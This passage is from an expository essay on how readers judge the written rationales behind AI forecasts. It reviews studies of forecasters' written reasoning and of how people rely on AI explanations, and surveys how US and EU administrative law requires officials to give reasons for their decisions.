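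For single forecasts, the pattern with the largest positive weight was a rationale that fitted the stated probability. Extreme confidence, such as writing that an event "will" happen, had the largest negative weight. More than 90% of the statistically significant correlations for individual patterns were in the predicted direction.

The score was more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for identifying the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The lowest group trailed the crowd by 0.13 on the Brier score, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.01 within the middle third and 0.02 within the top third.

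GPT-4o might have memorized the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015, which would have helped it recognize bad forecasts. To check, the researchers applied the same scoring to 42,809 rationales from another study, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were 0.16 per forecast and 0.46 per forecaster, so memorized outcomes probably explain little of the original result.

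### How people rated the same rationales

In the tournament's final season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale. These raters had already forecast the same questions, and they used a checklist of good forecasting practice from the tournament's training. The 2025 study also collected ratings of how helpful each rationale was to people revising their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues compared the ratings and the model-based scores on the same rationales, and the table shows how each correlated with accuracy.

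| Rationales | Model-based score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, per forecast | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, per forecaster | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 study, per forecast | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 study, per forecaster | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, raters' opinions of a single rationale barely predicted the forecast's accuracy. Their ratings instead rose with length, with a correlation of 0.62 between the ratings and the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to accuracy per forecast (−0.03 among these rationales). The raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence once the other patterns were taken into account, although it was the strongest warning sign. They often disagreed, and the average correlation between two people rating the same texts was 0.33.

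This comparison was unfair to the raters because they saw only the text, while GPT-4o also saw the probability. The raters therefore could not check whether the text fitted the probability, and that fit was the most informative pattern for single forecasts. The statistical model had also learned its weights from the outcomes of three earlier seasons. In the 2025 study, people did slightly better than the model-based score on single forecasts, so the tournament result does not show that readers always do this poorly. But their ratings also correlated more strongly with length (0.53) than with any of the reasoning patterns.

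In the tournament, people who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they had put in more work. A language model can write 2,000 words with no more research than it needs for 200, so the length of its rationale is a much weaker sign of effort. Length may still sway readers. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

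### When a model can be told what to write

The model-based score may not work as well on AI forecasts. A person who mentions a base rate has usually made the effort to find one, so the mention is evidence about the forecaster, but a model will mention one whenever its prompt requires it, as AlphaBet's prompt does. If every rationale contains a base rate, its presence can't help a reader choose between forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues' own procedure discards any pattern that has the same score on 99% of rationales.

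Prompting could also raise the score without improving the forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues found that no prompt reliably made models more accurate, including one that asked for base rates. Karvetski and colleagues caution that their patterns correlate with accuracy and may not cause it. When the tournament's organizers trained randomly chosen forecasters in probability, those forecasters wrote rationales with more statistical reasoning and more facts. So people can also learn to write this way, but a developer can change a model's writing overnight and for every forecast it makes.

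A match between the rationale and the forecast probability may be harder to fake. In the earlier illustration, a statistical correction turned 7% into 1.1%, but the reader saw an argument for 7%. A scorer given both the rationale and the final probability could notice the mismatch. This check would fail if the system had a model write a new rationale for 1.1%.

Some direct evidence on AI rationales comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast prediction-market questions from the same news and market prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the forecasting models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria: the choice of sources, the evidence taken from them, how well the reasoning combined that evidence, whether the forecast followed from the reasoning, and the treatment of uncertainty. The grades come from a sample of 100 events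 and the Brier scores from 1,367.

| Model | Average reasoning grade | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

GPT-5 had the best reasoning grade and the best Brier score, and Llama 4 Scout had the worst of both. The grades were less helpful for ranking the three models in between, as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the second-best reasoning grade but the second-worst Brier score. This resembles the result for human forecasters, where the score identified the weakest but did little to rank the rest. With only five models, the resemblance could be a coincidence.

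Some criteria barely separated the stronger models. The top four scored between 3.40 and 3.69 for their choice of sources, but between 2.93 and 4.14 for combining the evidence. A grader who looks mainly for respectable sources would therefore rate these models about the same.

Yang and colleagues also had people grade 170 of the predictions without seeing the model's grades. On average, the two sets of grades differed by less than half a point. This makes the automatic grader a reasonable substitute for a human one, but human graders can also favor reasoning that merely looks good. The averages also describe models rather than individual forecasts, so an official cannot use them to decide which of GPT-5's forecasts to doubt.

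### What an explanation does to its reader

Most experiments on readers of AI explanations use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure reliance (how often people follow the AI) separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. An explanation that helps people judge those answers should increase reliance on the right ones and reduce it on the wrong ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people to see whether explanations mislead readers mainly when they are written to persuade. Some participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, and others whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else.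 The rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each of the 20 test cases, all participants learned whether they had answered correctly.

None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral version. The exaggerated language of the extremely persuasive versions seems to have put some readers off. An exploratory analysis suggests that the extra reliance did not improve accuracy because it rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, which made people less able to tell them apart. Readers who are wary only of exaggerated language would miss this, because the neutral version had the clearest effect.

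*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an explanation from that of sources. Its 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI gave them the right answer to four and the wrong answer to four, but the researchers did not tell them this. Depending on the question, the AI gave only its answer, or added a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both.

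| What Theta gave | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of the share of right answers people followed and the share of wrong answers they rejected. People followed bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong.

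As in the income and exam predictions, the explanation raised reliance on right and wrong answers alike. It also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer, 65.3% of participants wrote one if there was no explanation, compared with 27.6% if there was. The figures for right answers were similar. This is a bad sign for accountability, which depends on somebody asking questions. A rationale gives officials more to ask about, but it may also make them feel they don't need to.

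Readers can also misjudge which text tells them how an AI reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers by the model DeepSeek R1 with different kinds of text, including R1's own reasoning trace and an argument for the answer by a second model that had played no part in producing it. Participants said the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer for 56.5% of the traces and 83.0% of the second model's arguments. Traces can also be unfaithful, but the second model's arguments were designed to justify the answer, not to report how R1 reached it.

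### Sources and visible contradictions

Sources were the most useful addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Links without an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link on any question. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

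These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Each question had only three, whereas the colds forecast came with 212. An official is unlikely to open more than a few of those, and a long list may suggest thorough research even if no one reads it.

Checking an answer oneself can also backfire. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The AI was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, and they got 73% of the questions right,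 compared with 74% for the others.

Contradictions within a text can make readers suspicious even if they do no research. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions on which they occurred.

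Even so, about seven in ten people accepted an answer that the paragraph below it refuted. The texts were under 180 words and needed no expert knowledge. A contradiction between page 2 and page 40 of a forecasting report would be much harder to spot. Better models will probably also contradict themselves less within a single text, so their answers could still be wrong without a contradiction to alert readers.

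### Arguments on both sides

A rationale could also include the case against its conclusion. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 people who had finished high school, divided into five groups. Each person judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. It had answered half of them correctly. The researchers chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve, and paid participants for each correct judgment.

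The last column below is a hypothetical calculation of how often each group would have judged correctly if the AI had been right 75% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they actually did.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | If the AI were right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 57% |
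| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 66% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 62% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 68% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 64% |

Readers who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. They also had the lowest rate of what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The rate was 40.9% for these readers, 43.9% for readers of one-sided arguments, and highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. These figures don't support the researchers' claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing no explanation.

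Each group made about 200 judgments, so a gap in accuracy of up to roughly 10 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance, and the largest gap in the table is 6.6 points. Overall, people judged as accurately with the full trace as with the two-sided text, but the full trace led them to accept more right answers, while the two-sided text led them to reject more wrong ones.

In a similar earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss four difficult questions with a language model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no significant benefit overall. Both groups would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. In an exploratory analysis, the two-sided arguments helped when the model was wrong. But they also made people less confident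 in the model generally, and because the model was usually right, the group that read them gave probabilities with a worse average Brier score (0.376 against 0.329).

The two studies are more consistent than their headline findings suggest. Arguments on both sides make readers more sceptical, which helps when the AI is often wrong but hurts when it is usually right. In the last column of the table, the two-sided text does worse than the full trace, and every group does worse than someone who accepts everything. Kim and colleagues make the same point about showing sources without an explanation, which worked best overall in their experiment only because Theta was wrong half the time.

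If a company wants its customers to make accurate decisions on average, this is a reason to encourage them to defer to a good forecaster, but it is a weaker reason where accountability is concerned. A person refused a grant because of a bad forecast needs somebody to notice that the forecast is bad. Accepting it along with the good ones does not help that person. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers given the two-sided text were the best at rejecting wrong answers, but they still accepted nearly half of them.

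### How far these tasks are from forecasting

Readers in these experiments probably had an easier job than readers of forecasts. The population of Brazil was already known, so a link could settle the question, but no source can settle whether colds will halve by 2040, or how much a disappointing trial should lower the forecast. Sources helped Kim and colleagues' participants, and they would also help readers judge the facts in a rationale, but perhaps not the step from those facts to 7%.

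The entrance exam is closer to forecasting in this respect, because readers could not work out the answer and had to rely on the text. But a proof or calculation can contain a definite error, while a forecast can rest on true facts and valid steps and still give one of them too much weight. The predictions about students and incomes are the most like forecasts in form, because each concerns an uncertain fact about a particular case. However, participants were told the answer within seconds and had 20 chances to learn how far to trust the AI, which an official reading forecasts about 2040 does not get.

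The tournament raters are the closest comparison, because they judged real forecasting rationales on questions they had thought about themselves. They had a checklist and forecasting experience, which made them far better prepared than most customers, but their ratings of single rationales still had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy.

Arguing both sides is also more complicated for a forecast. In the experiments, an answer was right or wrong, and people accepted or rejected it. A forecast of a 7% chance that colds will halve already allows for that outcome, so a list of reasons for and against halving mostly repeats what went into the number. To challenge the number, a reader would need the best arguments for a higher one, such as 15%, and for a lower one, such as 2%.

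## Why administrative law requires officials to give reasons

A reader with a good argument for a probability of 15% still needs someone who has to answer it. Government agencies often have to answer people who object to their decisions. In the United States, those people can challenge an agency's stated reasons in court, and a judge who finds the reasons inadequate can make the agency decide again. Judges usually review the reasons without finding out whether they actually motivated the official.

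### What agencies do and how courts review them

US federal agencies carry out statutes, often under broad powers from Congress. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, sets safety standards for cars. Agencies make general rules with the force of law and decide particular cases, such as whether a company may reorganize. By 2012, the code of agency rules was more than three times as long as the code of federal statutes, according to *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (Shapiro and Murphy, 2016).

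The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs most of this work. To make an ordinary rule, an agency must announce the proposal, accept public comments and publish the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. People with enough at stake can then sue. The court must set aside the agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", or on several other grounds. Judges applying this test examine the agency's reasoning and may not reject a policy just because they would have chosen a different one.

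The test was once very easy to pass. Pierce's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court required no findings, evidence or explanation from the agency. The agency's lawyer only had to suggest a plausible justification that the agency might have had, so a post hoc rationalization was enough. The modern test is stricter because courts began to hold agencies to the reasons the agencies themselves had given.

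### The grounds the agency gave

The rule that an agency's decision stands or falls on its own stated grounds comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A company that owned water, gas and electricity businesses needed the Commission's approval to reorganize. While the Commission was reviewing its plans, the company's managers bought about 8% of its preferred shares. Other preferred shareholders were to exchange their shares for stock in the new company. The Commission approved the plan only after the company changed it to make the managers give up the shares they had bought in return for the purchase price plus 4% interest.

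The Commission accepted that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price. Its stated reason for the order was that earlier court decisions barred people in such positions of trust from trading in this way. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the Commission's long experience supported a strict rule. The Court agreed that the Commission could set stricter standards than the courts had. But the Commission had not relied on that power in making its decision, so the Court did not uphold the order.

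An appeal court normally upholds a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. The Supreme Court explained that this rule does not apply when an agency's decision depends on a policy judgment that Congress left to the agency. If judges upheld the Commission's order on a policy ground that the Commission had not adopted, they would be making the policy themselves.

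If a federal health official refused Intercept a grant and gave the 7% forecast as the only reason, the *Chenery* rule would bar the government's lawyers from later defending the refusal by arguing that Intercept's budget was unsound, even if it was. But the rule does not establish whether the forecast influenced the official. It would apply in the same way to an official who read the forecast with an open mind and to one who had disliked the project from the start and then found the forecast.

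### From the facts to the choice

An agency can state its reasons in time and still reason badly. In 1977, the highway safety agency required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without any action by them. It expected about 60% of new cars to have airbags, but most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that people could detach. In 1981, the agency cancelled the entire requirement before it took effect, reasoning that so many people would detach the belts that it could no longer count on the safety benefits.

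In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. Even if the agency was right about the belts, that was a reason to stop manufacturers from using detachable belts and had no bearing on airbags. The agency still considered airbags effective, but it did not write one sentence about requiring them. The car industry's lawyers raised objections to airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The Court refused to consider these objections because the agency had not raised them itself.

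The decision set out the test that courts still use. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem or explained its decision in a way that contradicts the evidence. It also fails if its explanation is too implausible to reflect a difference of expert opinion.

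The agency's reasoning about belts was a closer question. The agency could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point increase in belt use, although surveys of drivers with automatic belts showed more than twice the usual rate of use. The Court accepted that agencies often have to act on incomplete evidence, but held that merely citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. The agency had to explain what the available evidence showed and, generally, why it was acting without looking for more.

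Four of the nine justices disagreed with part of the ruling. Justice Rehnquist wrote for them that a new administration may reasonably reassess the costs and benefits of a rule in light of its own philosophy. The majority's test allows this, but the new administration still has to explain the change.

### Reasons that come too late

An agency may be challenged over a decision it never explained in writing. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), local residents and conservation groups challenged federal funding for a motorway through a park in Memphis. The law allowed such a route only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation had approved it without stating any findings, and the lower courts had relied on sworn statements that the government prepared for the lawsuit.

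The Supreme Court called these statements "post hoc" rationalizations and ordered a new review based on the full record that the Secretary had when he made his decision. Because the record alone might not reveal his reasons, the Court allowed the lower court to ask for an explanation, or even have officials testify, but required it to treat a late explanation critically.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to reasons given by a department head. The case concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a program that let some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay for renewable two-year periods. It also made them eligible to work and receive certain benefits. In September 2017, the department's acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the program because the Attorney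 General had concluded that it was illegal.

The Attorney General's argument concerned the work permits and benefits, not the decision to let people stay. The Supreme Court found the same error as in the airbag case, because Duke had ended both without considering whether to keep letting people stay. She had also ignored the people who had enrolled in degrees, bought homes or started businesses in reliance on the program. The Court said the department had to weigh these interests, though they did not have to prevail.

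In June 2018, nine months after Duke's decision, her successor issued a memo that added reasons based on immigration policy. The Court refused to consider them because the department had not acted on them when it made the decision. According to Oyez's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California*, Justice Kavanaugh thought the memo explained the decision reasonably and should have counted. His objection has some force, because these reasons came from the official in charge rather than a lawyer in court. The department could rely on them only by making a new decision.

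### When the stated reason is not the real one

These rules concern what the agency wrote and when. They do not let opponents question officials about what they were thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), firms that sold livestock in Kansas City challenged a limit on their fees. A lower court had let them question the Secretary of Agriculture in person about how he studied the evidence and why he disregarded a memo from one of his officials. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should never have allowed this questioning. Nobody may question judges about how they reached a judgment, and the Court thought that officials deserved the same respect.

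Courts also accept that officials have reasons they do not state. A judge may not reject a sound justification merely because the official also had political motives. Under this approach, officials must justify a decision when they make it, but courts usually do not examine whether the stated reasons are the ones that led to it.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court departed from this. In 2018, the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau, part of his department, recommended using existing government records instead. It predicted that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%.

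A majority found the Secretary's choice reasonable. The Bureau would have to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people without the citizenship question, and 13.8 million with it. Neither method was clearly more accurate, and the law left the choice to the Secretary. A different majority still sent the decision back, because the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

The evidence came from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents and further inquiries during the lawsuit. The Secretary began working to add the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted it, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts to request the question, though neither enforces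 the Voting Rights Act.

The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary himself had contacted the Attorney General. Its letter asking for the question drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways to provide the data, the Justice Department declined.

The Supreme Court found none of these steps improper on its own. New officials often arrive with a policy in mind and then look for support, and someone who starts with a preference can still be persuaded by a good reason. But taken together, the documents indicated that the Secretary had wanted the question for some other reason and that his staff had arranged the request to justify it. The timing was especially strong evidence, because the request came months after he had started and so could not explain why he did. Researchers used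 forced answering to check for a similar pattern in a model, but judges cannot rerun an official's decision.

The Secretary never testified under oath, so the finding did not depend on his memory or candour. This was probably an advantage, because people can be poor at reporting their own reasons.

The same rationale could therefore be adequate as a justification but unacceptable as an explanation. But the Court's standard is much lower than faithfulness. In his dissent, Justice Thomas read the majority as objecting that the stated reason had played no part at all in the official's decision. An official who gives one real reason and omits a more important one would normally meet that standard. So would a model that cites a trial that had a small effect on its forecast but omits the market price that largely determined the forecast.

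Thomas objected that the Court had never rejected an agency's decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any controversial policy would now allege pretext and demand internal documents, drawing the courts into endless disputes. The majority tried to limit this risk by requiring a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before a court looks beyond the official record. That requirement will also let many false reasons survive, because opponents usually need internal documents to prove a reason false.

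### What gives stated reasons their force

Courts can use stated reasons to control decisions without relying on officials to be sincere, partly because the record is fixed. Judges consider the material the agency had and the reasons it gave when it decided, so the agency cannot improve its evidence or switch arguments after seeing the objections. In the census case, the government at first produced an incomplete record. Its opponents noticed because the Secretary disclosed in a later memo that he had been considering the question for some time.

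The opponents also have something to lose, because to sue they need standing, which generally means a concrete harm that the court can remedy. The insurance companies that challenged the cancellation of the airbag requirement had the money and the motive to study the agency's statement line by line. Under Mercier and Sperber's theory, one-sided reasoning needs an opponent, and a lawsuit provides one.

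The judge belongs to neither side and does not have to be an expert on cars or censuses. Most of the errors in these cases were decisions that the stated reasons did not support, as when the agency gave up on airbags because of an objection to belts. A generalist can see such an error once an opponent has pointed it out. It is much harder to judge whether detachable belts would increase seatbelt use, and courts mostly defer to the agency on such questions.

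Finally, the court can send the decision back, which lawyers call a remand. The agency then has to give better reasons or change its decision. After *Chenery*, the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", as the Supreme Court put it in 1947 when it upheld the new order. After the airbag ruling, the government required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. The 2020 census went ahead without a citizenship question. A remand therefore gives opponents a second chance without guaranteeing a different result, which is still more than Alexander could demand over the colds forecast.

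### Why reasons matter

Legal scholars explain the purpose of the duty to give reasons in several ways, which differ in how much sincerity they require. In *Giving Reasons* (1995), Frederick Schauer points out that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. If an official refuses Intercept's grant because projects with less than a 10% chance of success are a poor use of public money, that reason also applies to every other project below 10%. By giving it, the official commits to treating those projects the same way unless there is a good reason not to.

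This commitment constrains the official even if the reason was insincere. If the next month the department funds a project with a 5% chance, Intercept can point to the inconsistency. Schauer uses the same idea to explain why legal institutions sometimes avoid giving reasons. Juries, for example, usually give verdicts without reasons, so their verdicts don't commit anyone to a rule for future cases.

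Jerry Mashaw, who has written about "reasoned administration" in the United States and Europe, connects the duty to give reasons with respect for citizens. Agency officials hold power over people who did not elect them. When officials give reasons, they treat those people as capable of judging and disputing the decision, whereas a bare command only requires obedience. This account requires officials to be more sincere than Schauer's does, because someone given an invented reason has no real chance to dispute the decision.

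Eidelson, in *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021), finds a third purpose in the DACA and census rulings: making sure that an administration bears the political consequences of its choices. Courts had traditionally left politics to voters and Congress, and used this kind of review to catch errors, illegality and interference with experts. Eidelson argues that in these two cases the Court also protected the public's ability to judge the government. In Bovens's terms, the same reasons then serve two forums, the court and the electorate.

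On this view, late reasons are a problem because they reach the public after the controversy has passed, and invented ones because they lead voters to judge the wrong motive. Eidelson also objects to "buck-passing" explanations, in which officials present a choice as something they had to do. The administration said that the law required it to end DACA, and so avoided defending that choice as policy. An official who said that a 7% forecast left no choice about Intercept's grant would be doing much the same.

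Eidelson represented some of the parties who challenged the end of DACA, and the argument depends on a close reading of only two cases, both decided by five votes to four. But the argument helps explain why the Court looked for sincerity in the census case and not in most others. An insincere reason can be good enough if reasons serve only to commit an agency or to let a judge check its logic, but not if the public has to know what it is judging.

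### Long documents and slow decisions

Giving reasons takes agencies a lot of time and money. Shapiro and Murphy argue that agencies waste both on "exhaustive, impenetrable explanations" because a judge might strike down a rule years later over any point they failed to answer. Companies that oppose a rule can add to the work by submitting huge numbers of comments. The "concise general statement" required by the 1946 law is often no longer concise, and important rules can take many years. The Justice Department counts nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation before the 1984 version of the airbag and seatbelt standard, although some of that delay occurred because the regulating agency changed its mind.

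This criticism also matters to anyone who wants longer or more detailed rationales from forecasters. An agency that writes to survive a lawsuit has a reason to include every argument that might help, whether or not it influenced the decision. The public then gets a longer document in which the reasons that mattered are harder to find.

Shapiro and Murphy propose letting agencies defend a rule with reasons they think of later, provided the underlying information was open to public comment when they made the rule. They point out that courts already sometimes leave a badly explained rule in force while the agency repairs the explanation. The proposal would save time and preserve some sound rules, but it would also weaken the pressure on agencies to think the problem through before deciding, since they could more easily find reasons afterward. Public comment on the evidence does not prevent this,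 because the same evidence can support a reason that nobody had considered.

Another response is to keep the duty to give reasons but have judges apply it less strictly. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that courts should uphold any decision that is "reasonable and reasonably explained", even if it seems unwise. Bolinder traces this approach to cases before the 1946 Act, including one from 1936 in which Justice Cardozo looked for "the expression of a whim rather than an exercise of judgment". On questions of law, Bolinder wants no deference, following a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Less strict review would give officials less reason to write defensively, but courts would also uphold more poorly reasoned decisions.

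Pierce defends the strict version because American policy has become so unstable, with new presidents now often trying to reverse their predecessors' policies completely. As an example, Pierce cites the government's changes of legal position before the Supreme Court, which once happened about every other year. A recent study found as many as 20 in three years. If a government must support each reversal with reasons and evidence, fewer reversals will succeed. The delay that critics complain about is then partly a benefit, although this is a weak reason to delay an agency that is issuing a safety rule for the first time.

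Pierce concedes that the strict test is hard to find in the text of the 1946 Act, and that the Court's conservative majority, which emphasizes statutory text, could weaken it. In a unanimous 2025 decision, the Court still applied the duty to explain a change of position. But the Act does not cover the president, who has taken many of the most important recent actions directly. No statute requires the president to give reasons for those actions, so opponents cannot use the airbag test against them.

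### The duty to state reasons in the European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. This duty covers legislation as well as administrative decisions, whereas the US Congress does not generally have to give reasons for a statute. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes the administration's duty to give reasons in every person's right to good administration.

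EU judges ask whether a statement of reasons is clear enough for the people concerned to understand the decision and for a court to review it. They ask separately whether the reasons are correct. American courts tend to combine these questions under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. An EU decision with a clear but mistaken reason meets the duty to state reasons, though the court may still annul it for the mistake. How much an institution must write depends on the context, and a decision that harms a particular person usually needs more explanation than a general measure. As in the United States, an institution normally cannot supply missing reasons for the first time in court.

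The EU also has a separate rule against misuse of powers. A court can annul a measure if objective and consistent evidence shows that an institution adopted it only or mainly for a purpose other than the stated one. A court could therefore annul a measure if the stated reason played only a small part in the decision, though such a measure would probably survive under the American census ruling. But the challenger has to find the evidence, which will rarely be in the institution's published reasons.

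## How law treats predictions and reasons written by machines

An official who cites an AI forecast is asking a court to accept a prediction. US courts review predictions less strictly than most other parts of an agency's reasoning, but they expect an agency that uses a model to explain how the model works.

### Why courts defer to predictions

In the leading case, *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the commission that licenses US nuclear reactors had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody could check this assumption because no permanent storage site existed. An appeals court found it arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions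 within its special expertise.

The case for deference is that judges have no outcome to compare with the prediction and usually lack the training to choose between experts. If agencies had to wait for certainty, they could seldom act on long-term risks. But the Court also noted that the commission had disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose and made cautious estimates elsewhere in the rule.

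Courts can also defer to predictions based on thin evidence. The Federal Communications Commission loosened its limits on how many newspapers and broadcasters one company could own in a local market, predicting that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court acknowledged that the data were sparse but unanimously upheld the decision. The commission had asked the public for evidence and received little that contradicted its prediction, and the law does not generally require agencies to commission their own studies.

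The agency lost the airbag case, which was decided less than three weeks after the nuclear waste case. Courts defer to an agency's prediction, but the agency still has to explain how the prediction supports its decision.

It is unclear how much deference courts would give an AI forecast. The nuclear commission was predicting something within its own field. A health department does not exercise expertise by buying a forecast for $8, but its scientists could examine the forecast and adopt it as their own judgment, as agencies have long done with outside consultants' work.

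### What an agency must explain about a model

Agencies have relied on computer models for decades, so courts already have rules for them. Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the policy group Governing for Impact, summarize these rules and apply them to language models in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. Under these rules, responsibility for a decision must stay "with the agency rather than the computer". The agency must also explain the model's assumptions and method, know its limits and provide a "full analytical defense" of any part that someone challenges.

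That last phrase comes from *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), in which a federal appeals court upheld emission standards for new coal power plants. The standards rested partly on computer forecasts. The court also expected the agency to open its data and assumptions to public comment and to admit uncertainty.

A model that works well in general may be wrong for a particular case. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the same court set aside the Environmental Protection Agency's classification of an industrial chemical as high-risk. The agency had used a general model of how pollutants spread through the air without adequately explaining why it suited that chemical. The same objection could apply if an agency predicted the rate of colds in 2040 using an AI forecaster whose good record comes from questions that resolve within months.

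Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model to make rules would have to explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable. An agency could publish a persuasive rationale for a forecast and still explain almost none of this. FutureSearch's four reasons, for example, are about viruses, vaccines and nasal sprays, not the system that produced the 7%.

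The duty is harder to meet for a language model than for a traditional model. An agency can publish the equations of an air-pollution model and say why it chose each one. It can also publish an AI forecaster's prompts, runs and statistical corrections, but nobody can yet explain in similar detail how the language model turns articles into a probability. The agency would have to rely more on tests of how accurate the system is and how its forecasts respond to changes in the evidence.

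### The cancelled humanities grants

A recent American case involved officials who acted on reasons written by a machine. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and public education. Scholarly associations, an authors' organization and individual grantees sued. Federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

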